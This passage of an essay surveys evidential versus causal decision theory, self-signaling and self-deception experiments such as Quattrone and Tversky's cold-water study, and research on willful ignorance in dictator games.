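In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue that Lewis was right about the evidential rule but chose a poor case to prove it. The correct choice in Newcomb's problem is still disputed, and some reasons for taking one box have nothing to do with managing news. Under functional decision theory, for example, an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer. A predictor who works by modeling that procedure would have predicted differently, so the million depends on the procedure. The theory uses the causal formula but counts fewer things as beyond the agent's influence. It favors taking one box, and it would have the two programs send each other the money. But it wouldn't have the woman give up tea, because no decision procedure affects her genes.

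Isaacs and Levinstein therefore looked for a case in which only the evidential rule goes wrong. Captors are holding a man named John. They toss a fair coin in private and will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before they do either, he spends two rounds in a cell with a lamp. In each round the lamp flashes red with 90 percent probability if the coin landed tails and 10 percent if heads, and otherwise it flashes green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the lamp so that it will flash red in any later round. After each round the captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

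The effect of paying is easiest to see with 1,000 such prisoners, 500 of whom face torture and 500 of whom will go free. If none of them pays, 450 of the condemned men and 50 of the others see a red light in each round. If they all pay, the first round is the same, but everyone who saw red in it sees red again in the second. Of those who first saw green, 45 of the 50 condemned men and 45 of the 450 others see red in the second round.

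| Policy | Red lights seen by men facing torture | Red lights seen by men who will go free | Chance of torture, given a red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Always pay | 945 | 145 | 86.7% |

Rigging turns 90 green lights red, and half of those 90 appear to men who will go free. A man who sees a red light is therefore 3.3 percentage points less likely to be tortured if he pays than if he doesn't. If John regards torture as equivalent to losing a million dollars, that difference is worth about $33,000 to him as news, so by the evidential rule he should pay. But the captors torture 500 men under either policy, and the coin has already landed, so by the causal rule and by functional decision theory he should keep his dollar.

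Paying to rig the lamp now can't change the red light that John has just seen. Paying is still good news, because it suggests that he would also have paid in an earlier round, in which case the lamp was already rigged and the red light may mean nothing.

The evidentialist who pays not to look into Newcomb's box has a better excuse than John, who has no later decision to influence. She wants to stop herself from later taking both boxes, which she now considers the worse choice. The smoker in Carrillo and Mariotti's model similarly stays ignorant to control himself.

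The usual replies don't help John. If he feels inclined to pay but doesn't, he will conclude that he didn't pay in the other round either, because he is certain that his choices match. So he still learns something from his choice that he couldn't learn from his inclination. Men who pay are also worse off, since they face torture as often as men who don't and, on these figures, are $1.09 poorer on average. An evidentialist could add a rule against choosing an act that one would regret as soon as one had decided on it. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that this would probably stop John from paying, but they reject such rules because the rules sometimes forbid every available act.

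A more serious objection concerns how John should reason when he doesn't know which round it is. The table counts red lights, but some philosophers would count prisoners, because John learns only that he sees red at least once. Of the 1,000 men, 590 see red at least once, and 495 of those face torture. Both figures are the same whether or not the men pay, so John has no reason to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that this view, which few philosophers hold, would defeat their argument. They avoid the problem by adding a second coin, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim or the reverse. John can then never have the same experience twice, and all the major views on how he should reason about which round it is again give 90 and 86.7 percent.

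That variant also answers the suspicion that the fault lies in combining the evidential rule with a particular way of forming beliefs. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives a simple example of such a fault. Someone wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first time. At each waking he chooses Left, which pays 5 after heads, or Right, which pays 2 after tails. Beforehand, a policy of Left is worth 2.5 and a policy of Right is worth 2. On waking, he reasons that two wakings in three follow tails, so he puts tails at 2/3. If he is also an evidentialist, he values Left at 5/3 and Right at 8/3. He has counted the second waking twice, once in his belief about the coin and again in assuming that he will choose Right both times. But John's mistake doesn't depend on any one view about such beliefs. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping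 Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) had already described bets on which evidentialists lose money whichever of the two main views they hold.

### News about the world and news about the act

Ignoring all the news that an act brings can be foolish too. In a case by Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths and is confident that he isn't one, but he also thinks that only a psychopath would press the button. The causal rule uses his present confidence, so by that rule he should press it. Egan thinks pressing it would be plainly irrational, and *Egan and Agents* reverses Lewis's comparison, calling Paul the ostrich if he ignores the evidence that pressing the button would give him.

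Gallow's solution is to separate two kinds of news. An act can be a sign that the world is already good, and it can be a sign that the act itself will make things better. To isolate the second kind, he compares each act with its alternative in every state and only then takes the average:

Σₖ P(k | A) × [u(A, k) − u(B, k)]

The probabilities are those of the evidential rule, so the act still counts as evidence, but anything the agent would have under both acts cancels out. In Newcomb's problem the million cancels out, because if it is in the opaque box the player gets it either way. Taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so she should take both. By the same reasoning, the woman should drink her tea and John should keep his dollar. Paul should not press the button, because pressing it would be a sign that it is about to kill him.

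One of Gallow's examples shows what the causal rule misses. Death is waiting for a traveler in either Aleppo or Damascus, wherever he predicted she would go. If she goes to Damascus, there is a 90 percent chance that he is there. If she goes to Aleppo, the chance that he is there is 60 percent. By the causal rule, once she is confident that she will go to one city, she should go to the other. By Gallow's measure, if survival is worth 10 to her, choosing Aleppo brings the news that Aleppo is worse than Damascus by 2 (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10). Choosing Damascus brings the news that Damascus is worse than Aleppo by 8, so she should go to Aleppo.

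When comparing acts, an agent should count only the news about how much each act would improve things. Whatever the world has already provided is there under every option, so it gives no reason to choose one over another. Sometimes the act itself is the best evidence of how much it would improve things.

When Gallow's theory compares three or more options in pairs, the preferences can form a circle, with P better than Q, Q better than R, and R better than P. Gallow then discards the weakest preference. In some contrived cases this favors an act that does worse than another in every possible state, a drawback he accepts. Causalists also disagree about cases where each of two acts would be the better choice if a predictor had foreseen it, and Weatherson counts four families of causal theory that differ on them.

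### The patient's cuff again

An evidentialist wouldn't approve of most evidence management. Take the patient from the first section, who brings an oversized cuff to get a low blood pressure reading. Learning that she had brought it wouldn't be evidence that her pressure was low, and might suggest that she was worried about it. By the evidential rule, then, she shouldn't bother with the cuff unless she has something else to gain, such as cheaper insurance. Ahmed makes a similar point about a pill that would convince people that everything is fine, and Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the evidential rule doesn't recommend taking it. John's case is unusual because he is uncertain whether he has already tampered with the lamp.

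Even evidential decision theory supports evidence management only when the act is a real sign of something good, given what the agent knows before acting. Lewis and his opponents disagree about whether being such a sign is ever a good enough reason to choose an act, and if Isaacs and Levinstein are right, it sometimes isn't.

Evidential and causal decision theory can both be used to judge a choice whether or not the person who made it was following them, as Gallow notes, but neither predicts what people will do. Someone convinced of causal decision theory may still leave a medical result unopened, and the people in Quattrone and Tversky's cold-water experiment may never have consulted a rule. Nor do the theories predict what a machine will do. Its behavior depends on how its developers built and trained it, and only observation can show whether it chooses acts for the news they bring.

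## Self-signaling: acting to learn something good about oneself

People sometimes choose an act for what they can learn from it about themselves. The best-known evidence comes from two experiments, one on pain and one on voting, which Quattrone and Tversky reported in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984).

### The cold-water experiment

The 38 volunteers were Stanford undergraduates. According to the Stanford University News Service, they thought they had joined a study of how rapid changes in temperature affect heart rate after exercise. Each held a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear, which PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* puts at 30 or 40 seconds. They then rode an exercise bike and heard a short lecture about two types of heart, one of which supposedly brought more illness and an earlier death. Half the students heard that people with the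 healthy type can stand cold water for longer after exercise, and the other half heard that they can stand it for less time. After hearing these claims, all of which the researchers had made up, the students put their arms back in the water.

On the second trial, most students changed how long they kept their arms in the cold water in the direction they thought was a sign of good health. Those who thought endurance was a good sign kept their arms in longer, and the others took them out sooner. Neither the exercise nor getting used to the cold can explain these opposite changes. A wish to look tough can't explain them either, because it wouldn't make students take their arms out sooner.

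The researchers then asked the students whether they had changed their times on purpose. Twenty-nine said no and nine said yes, though many of the nine also claimed that the water had changed temperature. PsyBlog reports that 60 percent of those who said no believed they had the healthy type of heart, compared with 20 percent of those who said yes. It seems that people who noticed what they were doing could no longer take comfort from it. But 20 percent of nine is only about two people, and if admitting and believing were unrelated, a gap at least this large would still arise about one time in 16. Students who already doubted that their hearts were healthy may also have been more willing to admit changing their times.

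Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the deniers believed they hadn't tried to shift their times and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, grants that many students tried and that most denials were sincere, but sees no need for the second belief. He imagines a woman who enrolls in law school to win her parents' love while believing that she simply wants to be a lawyer. Her motive guides her although she doesn't believe, at any level, that it does. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that whatever shifts a student's time must register both the natural limit and the shifted one. That may be so, but a student could register both limits without believing that they had moved one, and the experiment doesn't require that belief. Denial was also easy in the experiment because, as Quattrone and Tversky pointed out, most people think their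 pain threshold is beyond their control.

### The voting experiment

In the second experiment, 315 undergraduates read about an election and said whether they would vote in it. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of notes by graduate students, describes a scenario in which the student supports Party A in a two-party country. Each party has four million supporters, and another four million voters are independent. Some students read that both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the result. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party with more of its own supporters voting would win.

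More students said they would vote under the second theory, although one ballot has the same effect under both. The theories differ in what a supporter can infer from her own decision to vote. If turnout among supporters decides the election, she can take her decision as a sign that people like her will vote too, and that her party will win. Students who read this theory were also more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, call this self-signaling "magical" because the voter feels that she is causing other people to vote.

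The students gave up nothing by answering as they did, and Wikisum objects that people may not behave in a real election as they say they would on a questionnaire. The second theory also makes the supporters responsible for the result, so a student who said she would vote might have wanted to do her share, without thinking of her vote as a sign of anything. The cold-water experiment is better evidence because the students had to bear pain, or cut short an effort, to produce the sign.

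### A formula for good news about oneself

Prelec and Bodner model a person who is unsure of some trait of her own, such as generosity or willpower. Her gut "knows" the trait, in the sense that it influences what she does, but she can't discover it by introspection. When she chooses an act x, she gets

Total utility = u(x, θ) + λ Σ V(θ) × [f(θ | x) − f(θ)]

Here θ (theta) is the trait, and the sum runs over all the forms it might take. The first term, u(x, θ), is outcome utility, which is what a person with that trait gets from the act's consequences. The rest is diagnostic utility, the pleasure or pain of what she learns about herself from the act. V(θ) is how good it would be to learn for certain that she has the trait, f(θ) is how likely she thinks that is before she acts, and f(θ | x) is how likely she thinks it is afterward. The weight λ (lambda) is how much she cares about such news.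 Evidential decision theory leaves out the first term, because it scores an act without reference to a trait the agent can't detect.

Suppose a collector asks a woman for 25 cents, and she thinks she is equally likely to be generous or selfish. Giving is worth 1 to a generous person and −1 to a selfish one, and refusing is worth 0 to both. Learning that she is generous would be worth 10 to her, learning that she is selfish would be worth 0, and λ is 0.5. Her present self-image is therefore worth 5. She would gain 0.5 × (10 − 5), or 2.5, from becoming certain that she is generous, and lose 2.5 from becoming certain that she is selfish.

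What she learns from giving depends on how she interprets it. If she takes her acts at face value, she assumes that she chose for the sake of the outcome alone. A selfish person would then have kept the quarter, so giving it proves that she is generous. If she discounts for her motive, she takes into account that a selfish person might also give in order to feel generous. Here is how the choice looks if she is in fact selfish:

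| | Takes the gift at face value | Discounts for the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that she is generous after giving | 100% | 50% |
| Belief that she is generous after refusing | 0% | 0% |
| Total utility of giving | −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Total utility of refusing | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Selfish and generous women alike give the quarter in both cases. A woman who takes the gift at face value becomes certain that she is generous, with an even chance of being wrong. Someone who updates correctly can't get good news like this, because her average belief that she is generous must stay at 50 percent.

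The woman who discounts knows that both generous and selfish people give, so she learns nothing by giving the quarter. She gives anyway, to avoid bad news about herself. Refusing would be convincing evidence that she is selfish, since a generous person would have no reason to refuse. Prelec and Bodner compare this to compulsive hand-washing, where washing never proves that the hands are clean but not washing proves that they are dirty.

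An act chosen for the signal can still be good evidence if it costs enough. Suppose the collector asks for $20, and giving it is a loss of 1 to a generous woman and a loss of 6 to a selfish one. The generous woman gives, because −1 + 2.5 is better than −2.5. The selfish woman refuses, because −6 + 2.5 is worse than −2.5. A woman can now learn something from her gift even if she knows that she wants to feel generous. But the generous woman has given away $20 that she would have kept if she had already been sure she was generous. Prelec and Bodner think that people who recognize this motive in themselves will make larger sacrifices to compensate and tend toward rules built on "always" and "never".

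They suspect that most people are closer to the face-value case, since people tend to rate themselves too highly. But someone who gives only because she wants to, and suspects herself of doing it for the credit, will think worse of herself than she should.

Bodner tested one consequence of the model with pledges to charity. Participants promised an amount they would pay only if someone called on them. If the chance of a call is low, the pledge costs little on average but can still feel generous. Participants who considered themselves insufficiently altruistic responded more strongly to the odds than others did, and were relatively more generous when they were unlikely to have to pay. If they were discounting, they shouldn't have learned much from such pledges, because a selfish person would make them too. In the example above, a $20 pledge with a one in ten chance of a call costs the selfish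 woman only 0.6, so she would make it.

### Willpower and identity

Prelec finds the same motive in the Calvinist doctrine of predestination. Calvin taught that God had already decided whom to save, and that nothing a person did could change this. Believers nevertheless lived strictly. The sociologist Max Weber argued that good works relieved their fear of damnation, because they were a sign of being among the saved. Since a lapse was a sign of damnation, a believer couldn't make up for it with good works later.

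A smoker who wants to quit is in a similar position, because one cigarette does negligible harm. In Prelec's example, the cigarette is worth 3 units to him if deep down he expects to smoke forever, and 1 unit if he expects never to smoke again. Good news about his future is worth 2 units. He will therefore smoke the cigarette only if deep down he expects to go on smoking, so refusing it is sound evidence that he doesn't. The choice must be free, though, because he would learn nothing about his future from smoking at gunpoint.

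Prelec and Bodner distinguish two people who might resist a temptation because of what resisting shows about them. Tom and Harry each have the chance of a casual sexual encounter. Tom doesn't want to be the kind of man who desires such encounters, while Harry only wants to believe that he won't have them often. Both resist more than they would if the choice revealed nothing. But if each becomes so strict that only a very strong temptation can overcome him, abstaining shows Tom little, and a lapse shows that his appetite is probably strong. Harry can be more relaxed about a lapse, because he knows that such strong temptations are rare.

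Diagnostic utility can also deter people from doing something useful. Prelec and Bodner describe a man who is considering a dating service. Joining would introduce him to more partners, but it would also make him admit to himself that he hasn't found one in the usual way. That admission would hurt as soon as he signed up, before he had met anyone.

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain self-signaling by dividing a person into earlier and later selves. Earlier selves influence the beliefs of later ones, who, in Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's description of this approach, recall what they did but not why. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004) applies this to self-control. Suppose a dieter will persist only as long as she thinks she is at least 50 percent likely to succeed. She now puts her chances at 60 percent, and eating one dessert would lower that estimate to 40. Eating it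 would therefore end the diet, even though the dessert has few calories. She couldn't excuse it later as a result of hunger, because she would have forgotten how hungry she was.

Her refusal has causal value because it preserves the confidence that keeps her on the diet. To that extent she isn't managing her evidence, and neither was the man who stayed ignorant of the harm of smoking to control his later self. Bénabou and Tirole also show that someone who is too afraid of what a lapse would reveal may keep a rule when breaking it would be sensible. They suggest that some cases of miserliness, workaholism and anorexia arise this way.

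Their *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011) extends the idea to people who care about who they are and infer their values from their past choices. A man who considers his friendship priceless may refuse even to think about what he would accept to betray it, because weighing an offer would suggest that the friendship has a price. People who have invested a lot in an identity may keep investing in it, because they have more to lose from evidence that it is worth little. In these cases the belief may be valuable in itself, as in Prelec and Bodner's model, which strengthens the case for calling the act evidence management.

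### Self-deception for a $40 prize

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec apply the formula to self-deception by treating a statement as an act that can bring good news. They separate deep belief, which drives what a person does and says, from stated belief and from experienced belief, which is what the person feels after making the statement. One of them once saw a case where these seemed to differ, at a gathering of doctoral students. A student with little to show for six years of work announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. A friend told her that she never would, and she threw a glass of sherry at him. She may have believed her announcement. Or she may have known that her prospects were poor and made it because saying the opposite would have been too convincing, in which case the friend's remark hurt because it didn't surprise her.

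They tested the idea on 85 Princeton students, using Korean characters that the students couldn't read. In the first phase, each student judged whether each of 100 characters looked more male or more female. A judgment earned 2 cents if it matched the majority opinion of an earlier group. In the second phase, the students saw the same characters in a different order. Before each one appeared, the student guessed whether it would be male or female, and then judged it again after seeing it. Correct guesses and correct judgments earned 2 cents each, but nobody learned their score until the end.

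A student who has guessed "male" and then sees a character that looks female can admit that she guessed wrong or decide that the character looks male after all. Changing her judgment can't make her guess correct, because the answer key is fixed, and it will probably lose her the 2 cents for a correct judgment. But it may help her believe that she is guessing well. To make that belief more attractive, the researchers offered one group of students a $40 bonus for being among the three best guessers, while in the other group the bonus went to the three best judges.

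Let a be the value to her of a correct guess and c the value of a correct judgment. Suppose she guessed male, is sure deep down that the character is female, and sees through her own motives. If she always confirms her guesses, a confirmation gives her no information, so her guess still has a 50 percent chance of being right. Contradicting the guess would reduce that chance to zero. By confirming, she avoids bad news worth λ × a × 0.5 but gives up c, so she confirms whenever λ is greater than 2c/a, even if she doesn't believe the judgment she gives. The formula also predicts that a bonus for guessing, which raises a, will produce more confirmations than a bonus for judging, which raises c.

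That is what happened. Students with the bonus for judging changed their judgment in a way that made their guess look right in 18.3 percent of trials, and in a way that made it look wrong in 11.7 percent. The second figure measures ordinary inconsistency. With the bonus for guessing, the figures were 23.4 and 8.6 percent, so the gap grew from 6.6 to 14.8 percentage points.

Confirming their own guesses made the most biased students less accurate. These 30 students started out as the best judges, with 66.2 percent correct, but fell to 62.8 percent in the second phase. They didn't gain confidence either. Confirming a guess raised confidence most in students who confirmed about 65 percent of their guesses, while the most biased group confirmed 76 percent. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think the most biased students must have realized that no one guesses that well by luck. The researchers didn't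 measure awareness directly, but these students also confirmed their guesses unusually fast, which doesn't suggest that they were searching the character for male features.

The study had no group without a bonus, so the two groups may have differed only because the students rewarded for judging judged more carefully, while the other group was no more hopeful than usual. Some students in the judging group were also strongly biased. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec allow that these students may have disliked admitting a mistake, even when little money depended on it.

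### Signals to oneself and to others

In the cold-water experiment, the researchers could see how long each student lasted, so a student might have wanted to appear healthy or to give them the result they seemed to expect. Two later sets of experiments make these explanations less likely but do not rule them out.

Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, distinguish observing something from intervening in it. A barometer reading is evidence about the weather only if nobody has moved the needle. Similarly, people who adjust their own behavior can learn something good from it only if they treat it as something they merely observed. In four experiments with a dot-tracking task, the researchers found that people shifted their performance toward the favorable sign when feedback was vague, but not when it was precise. Participants who wanted to please the experimenter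 should have found that easier with precise feedback, though it might also have made them afraid of getting caught.

*Effort denial in self-deception* (Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman, 2014) reports an experiment in which women changed how much pain they tolerated when this was supposedly a sign of how good their future skin would be. Their reports of how hard they had tried changed in the opposite direction. The same pattern appeared in a search for hidden pictures that supposedly revealed self-control. This fits the 29 deniers in the cold-water study well, but a participant who was trying to impress the experimenter would have had the same reason to hide her effort.

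Other researchers have varied what the audience can see. Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2012) studied businesses that let customers name their own price. Fewer people bought a product when they could name their price than when it had a low fixed price, although they could have paid almost nothing. The researchers argue that people feel bad about paying less than seems appropriate, so they would rather not buy. Customers at a restaurant in Vienna paid more when they paid anonymously than when others could see the amount, which is hard to explain as a wish to impress other people.

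Zachary Grossman (2015) found less support for self-signaling. In his experiment, people decided whether to share money with a stranger, and a random device sometimes overrode their decision. Grossman varied the chance of an override and what the stranger would learn. If people give to feel generous, they should give more readily when their choice is unlikely to count, as Bodner's participants did with their pledges. Grossman found evidence that people were signaling to the stranger, but little that they were signaling to themselves. So a social audience explains at least some behavior that looks like self-signaling, and researchers need to account for this in any experiment where someone else sees the choice.

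### Does the inference motivate the act?

The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in his theory of self-perception that people learn about their own attitudes much as an outside observer would, by watching what they do. A man who notices that he gives to every charity collector concludes that he must be generous. Bem's theory covers the step from act to belief in the Prelec–Bodner model, but it doesn't say that people act in order to reach that belief.

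In the cold-water experiment, the students heard what the sign meant between the first and second trials. If they had only drawn conclusions from their behavior, those with bad results would have concluded that they had bad hearts, and the lecture would not have affected their times. Their times changed, so what they expected to infer must have influenced what they did, unless they were performing for the experimenters. Self-perception alone can't explain the bonus effect in the Princeton experiment either, because a prize for guessing doesn't change what a character looks like.

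Cognitive dissonance is harder to separate from self-signaling. On this theory, conflict between people's beliefs and acts makes them uncomfortable, and they change one or the other to reduce the discomfort. The theory usually explains what happens after an act. For example, someone who has written an essay against her own opinion may move her opinion toward the essay. Nothing the cold-water students had done conflicted with their beliefs about their hearts, so the theory in this form doesn't predict that they would change their times. But a Princeton student who has guessed "male" and sees a female-looking character faces a conflict, and a larger bonus for guessing could make it more uncomfortable. Dissonance can therefore explain most of that experiment's results about as well as self-signaling can.

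David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) repeated the essay experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Writing against their own view shifted people's attitudes more than writing a neutral essay did. But stressing that participants were free to refuse made no significant difference, although dissonance theory predicts a larger shift when people feel free. This also poses a problem for self-perception and self-signaling. If only free acts are informative, as Prelec's example of the cigarette at gunpoint implies, people should learn more about themselves from an essay they chose to write than from one they felt obliged to.

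## Avoiding information one would rather not have

People who signal to themselves work to produce a good sign, but it is often easier to leave a bad one undiscovered. Willful ignorance means avoiding information that would make an action hard to justify, which leaves people free to act that way. For example, shoppers who never ask who sewed their cheap shirts can keep buying them. Economists study this behavior with a game played for a few dollars.

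### A button that costs nothing to press

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang introduced the game in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006). One participant, called the dictator, chooses between two options that decide what he and an anonymous stranger will earn. Option A always pays him $6 and option B always pays him $5. The stranger's pay depends on which of two equally likely versions of the game they are in:

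| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Dictator $6, stranger $1 | Dictator $6, stranger $5 |
| Option B | Dictator $5, stranger $5 | Dictator $5, stranger $1 |

The dictator sees both versions and can click a button to find out which one applies. Clicking is free, and the stranger never learns whether he clicked.

In a comparison group, 19 dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, and 74 percent of them gave up the extra dollar. Another 32 could choose whether to know, and only 56 percent of them clicked to find out. Of those in this second group whose interests did conflict with the stranger's, 37 percent chose the fair option. Three-quarters of those who had looked chose it, and none of those who hadn't. The samples are small, as Bénabou and Henkel (2025) point out in *Identity as Self-Image*.

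The result is odd because so many people in the comparison group were willing to pay $1 to give a stranger $4. On average, a dictator who looks and then acts fairly gets 50 cents less than one who takes the $6 blindly, and the stranger gets $2 more. By Good's theorem, the free information can't hurt a dictator who cares only about who gets what. Only the 26 percent who take the $6 even when they know it does harm have no use for the information, yet 44 percent didn't click to see it. One attraction of ignorance is that a dictator who hasn't looked can tell himself that A is no worse for the stranger than B, since each pays the stranger $3 on average.

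In the original experiment, dictators had to click to learn the stranger's payoffs, so staying ignorant took slightly less effort and was the default. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on that experiment, removed both differences by making dictators open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the payoffs. Dictators then took their own cash from an envelope, so even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Fifty-three percent opened the folder that kept them ignorant. When interests conflicted, 78 percent of dictators who had to know the payoffs chose fairly, compared with 22 percent of those who could avoid knowing. These results come from only 27 dictators among 54 participants.

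### Who looks, and who would have been fair

The pattern holds in larger samples. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people who had played some variation of this game. Forty percent avoided the information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when researchers provided it, a fall from 55 to 39 percent according to Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*. Most of the studies took place in Germany and the United States, as Reynolds (2023) notes in *Why do we engage in wilful ignorance?*, so the average may not hold elsewhere.

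People who chose to look were about 7 points more likely to be altruistic than people who had no choice about knowing. In Scientific American, Linh Vu and Margarita Leib argue that this gap must reflect a motive, because confusion, laziness or indifference alone would not have produced it. They are right about confusion and laziness, provided that these are equally common among generous and selfish people. But indifference would produce such a gap. A dictator who will take the $6 whatever he learns may skip the button because he has no use for the answer, rather than because he wants an excuse. Those who look will then be more generous on average. The gap is therefore good evidence of sorting, meaning that generous people are more likely to look, but weaker evidence of why the others don't.

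Of every 100 participants, about 60 looked at the information, and about 62 percent of those chose altruistically, which makes 37 altruistic choices. If the researchers had told all 100, there would have been 55. Unless looking itself makes people kinder, the other 18 must be among the 40 who didn't look. So nearly half of the people who avoided the information would have acted altruistically if someone had given it to them. Indifference can't explain why these people didn't look, because they would have cared about the answer once they had it. Either they weren't paying attention or they preferred not to know.

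### How chosen ignorance can work as an excuse

This excuse looks too transparent to work. A dictator who knows that he chose not to look should apparently think no better of himself than if he had taken the money knowingly. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, show that he can think better of himself even if he reasons perfectly. A person in their model gets

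u = a(θW − c) − kI + μE[θ]

Here a is 1 if she makes a sacrifice and 0 if she doesn't, c is how much she loses by making it, and W is how much it helps the other person. I is 1 if she looks, and k is how much she loses by looking. Her concern for others is θ, which she can't observe directly, much as in Prelec and Bodner's model. E[θ] is the concern she infers from what she did and what she knew at the time, and μ is how much she cares about that inference.

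Suppose that 50 of 100 dictators are selfish, 25 are lukewarm and 25 are generous. The selfish ones care about neither the stranger nor their self-image, and look out of curiosity. Giving up $1 so that the stranger gets $4 more is a net loss of 20 cents to a lukewarm person and a net gain of 60 cents to a generous one. For both, self-image is worth 40 cents if they are sure they are generous, 20 cents if they are sure they are lukewarm, and nothing if they are sure they are selfish. A lukewarm woman then faces these possibilities:

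| What she does | Who acts this way | Her self-image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has to know about the conflict, and gives | Lukewarm and generous people | 30 cents | 10 cents |
| Has to know about the conflict, and takes the $6 | Selfish people | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't look, and takes the $6 | Lukewarm people | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| Looks, finds a conflict, and gives | Generous people | 40 cents | 20 cents |
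| Looks, finds no conflict, and takes the $6 | Generous and selfish people | 13 cents | 13 cents |

If she has to know, she gives, because 10 cents is better than nothing. If she can choose whether to find out, she doesn't, because finding out is worth about 17 cents on average and not knowing is worth 20. The share of fair choices in a conflict therefore falls from 50 percent to 25 percent.

She correctly concludes that she is lukewarm. By staying ignorant, she avoids having to choose between paying a dollar and proving that she is selfish. The published version of the paper, *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), describes ignorance as preserving the idea that the person would have acted virtuously with full information, and in this example she would have. The model doesn't guarantee avoidance, because it also has an equilibrium in which people think so badly of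 ignorance that nobody with a self-image to protect chooses it.

Grossman and van der Weele tested the theory in two experiments. In the first, some dictators could find out which version of the game they were in before choosing, and 54 percent of them stayed ignorant. Others could find out only after entering a choice for each version, and just 26 percent of them stayed ignorant. People who care only about payoffs should stay ignorant more often in the second group, because the information comes too late to affect their choice. But a dictator who has already written down that he would take the $6 when the players' interests conflict can no longer protect his self-image by not looking.

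In the second experiment, dictators in one group had to pay €0.50 to remain ignorant, and four of the 33 (12 percent) did. With so few people, confusion could explain some of these choices. The questionnaires provide some evidence of deliberate avoidance, though. Of 11 people who stayed ignorant when information was free, three said they wanted to avoid a bad conscience and two said they wanted to avoid having to be nice. Strangers also judged a dictator who took the money in ignorance less harshly than one who took it knowingly. Courts often refuse this leniency to people they find willfully blind.

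Part of the motive may be social. Three dictators who had looked and then taken the money when interests conflicted wrote on the questionnaire that they hadn't known, which is hard to explain unless they cared what the experimenters thought. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, complain that researchers have never properly specified why the effect occurs, and distinguish three possible reasons: people may expect others to think badly of them, think that the situation makes selfishness more acceptable, or expect to feel guilty.

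### The same game without a selfish option

Laziness could also explain part of the first experiment's result. A dictator who looks before choosing may have to think about a hard case, while one who has already entered both choices has done that thinking. To measure how much avoidance has nothing to do with self-image, Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran a control condition in which the dictator's pay went to a third person. The dictator then decided only how much two other people would earn. He could look and do whatever seemed right without losing money, so if he still didn't look, it wasn't to protect his image.

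Exley and Kessler ran four studies with 4,626 people in all. These are the shares who avoided the information:

| | Dictator's own pay involved | Only other people's pay involved |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 62–72% | 41–55% |
| First person earns the same under A and B | 44–47% | 43–45% |
| Same, but the dictator must say whether he wants to look | 25% | 20% |

The first row shows that image concerns explain some of the avoidance. Avoidance was 13 to 21 percentage points higher when dictators could gain from it, but this difference is only 19 to 34 percent of all the avoidance in the original game. Earlier researchers usually compared the share of people who avoid information with the share who are selfish when they know the facts. In three of these studies, that method would have attributed more than half of the avoidance to image concerns.

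Among dictators who chose only for others, avoidance fell by about 10 points when the first person earned the same under both options. Some people apparently dislike having to choose between two strangers, or learning that they are in the worse version of the game. Avoidance fell most when dictators had to say, before doing anything else, whether they wanted to look. Exley and Kessler suggest that this helps people who are confused, inattentive or unwilling to read another screen. Few were badly confused, since 98 percent picked the option that was better for everyone when they knew that interests aligned.

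In the three online studies, the chance to avoid information raised selfish choices by 20 points or more, while image concerns accounted for only 13 to 17 points of avoidance. On these estimates, some people must have skipped the button for other reasons and then taken the money. Exley and Kessler imagine such a person as happily surprised that he can benefit himself without knowing for certain that he is being selfish. He isn't managing his evidence, because he didn't choose ignorance for the benefit it gave him.

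Exley and Kessler's estimate could be too low, because people may be more careful when their own pay depends on the choice. Carelessness would then explain less of the avoidance in the original game than in the control. Exley and Kessler found no sign that dictators cared less about the game when others got the money, but they checked this with payoffs that gave the dictator the same amount whatever he chose.

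Results vary widely, partly because small details matter. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) found ignorance rates from 16 to 73 percent in 14 studies of the game, with a median of 44 percent. People avoid information more under time pressure and less when being fair costs them little. Putting the decision to look and the choice of payoffs on separate screens substantially reduced avoidance in one experiment but made almost no difference in another. Studies in Norway, and others in which people decided about donations, have found no effect. Grossman and Hua list several of these differences as unexplained.

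Defaults have a particularly strong effect on avoidance. In a 2014 experiment, Grossman found that avoidance was much lower when people had to choose actively than when they stayed uninformed by default, and it almost vanished when they would see the information unless they declined it. Laziness could explain this, but so could a desire to protect one's self-image, because it is easier to overlook not pressing a button to reveal the information than pressing one marked "don't tell me". Exley and Kessler's results favor laziness or inattention, since requiring a choice reduced avoidance just as much when no one's image was at risk.

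### News about one's own health, money and ability

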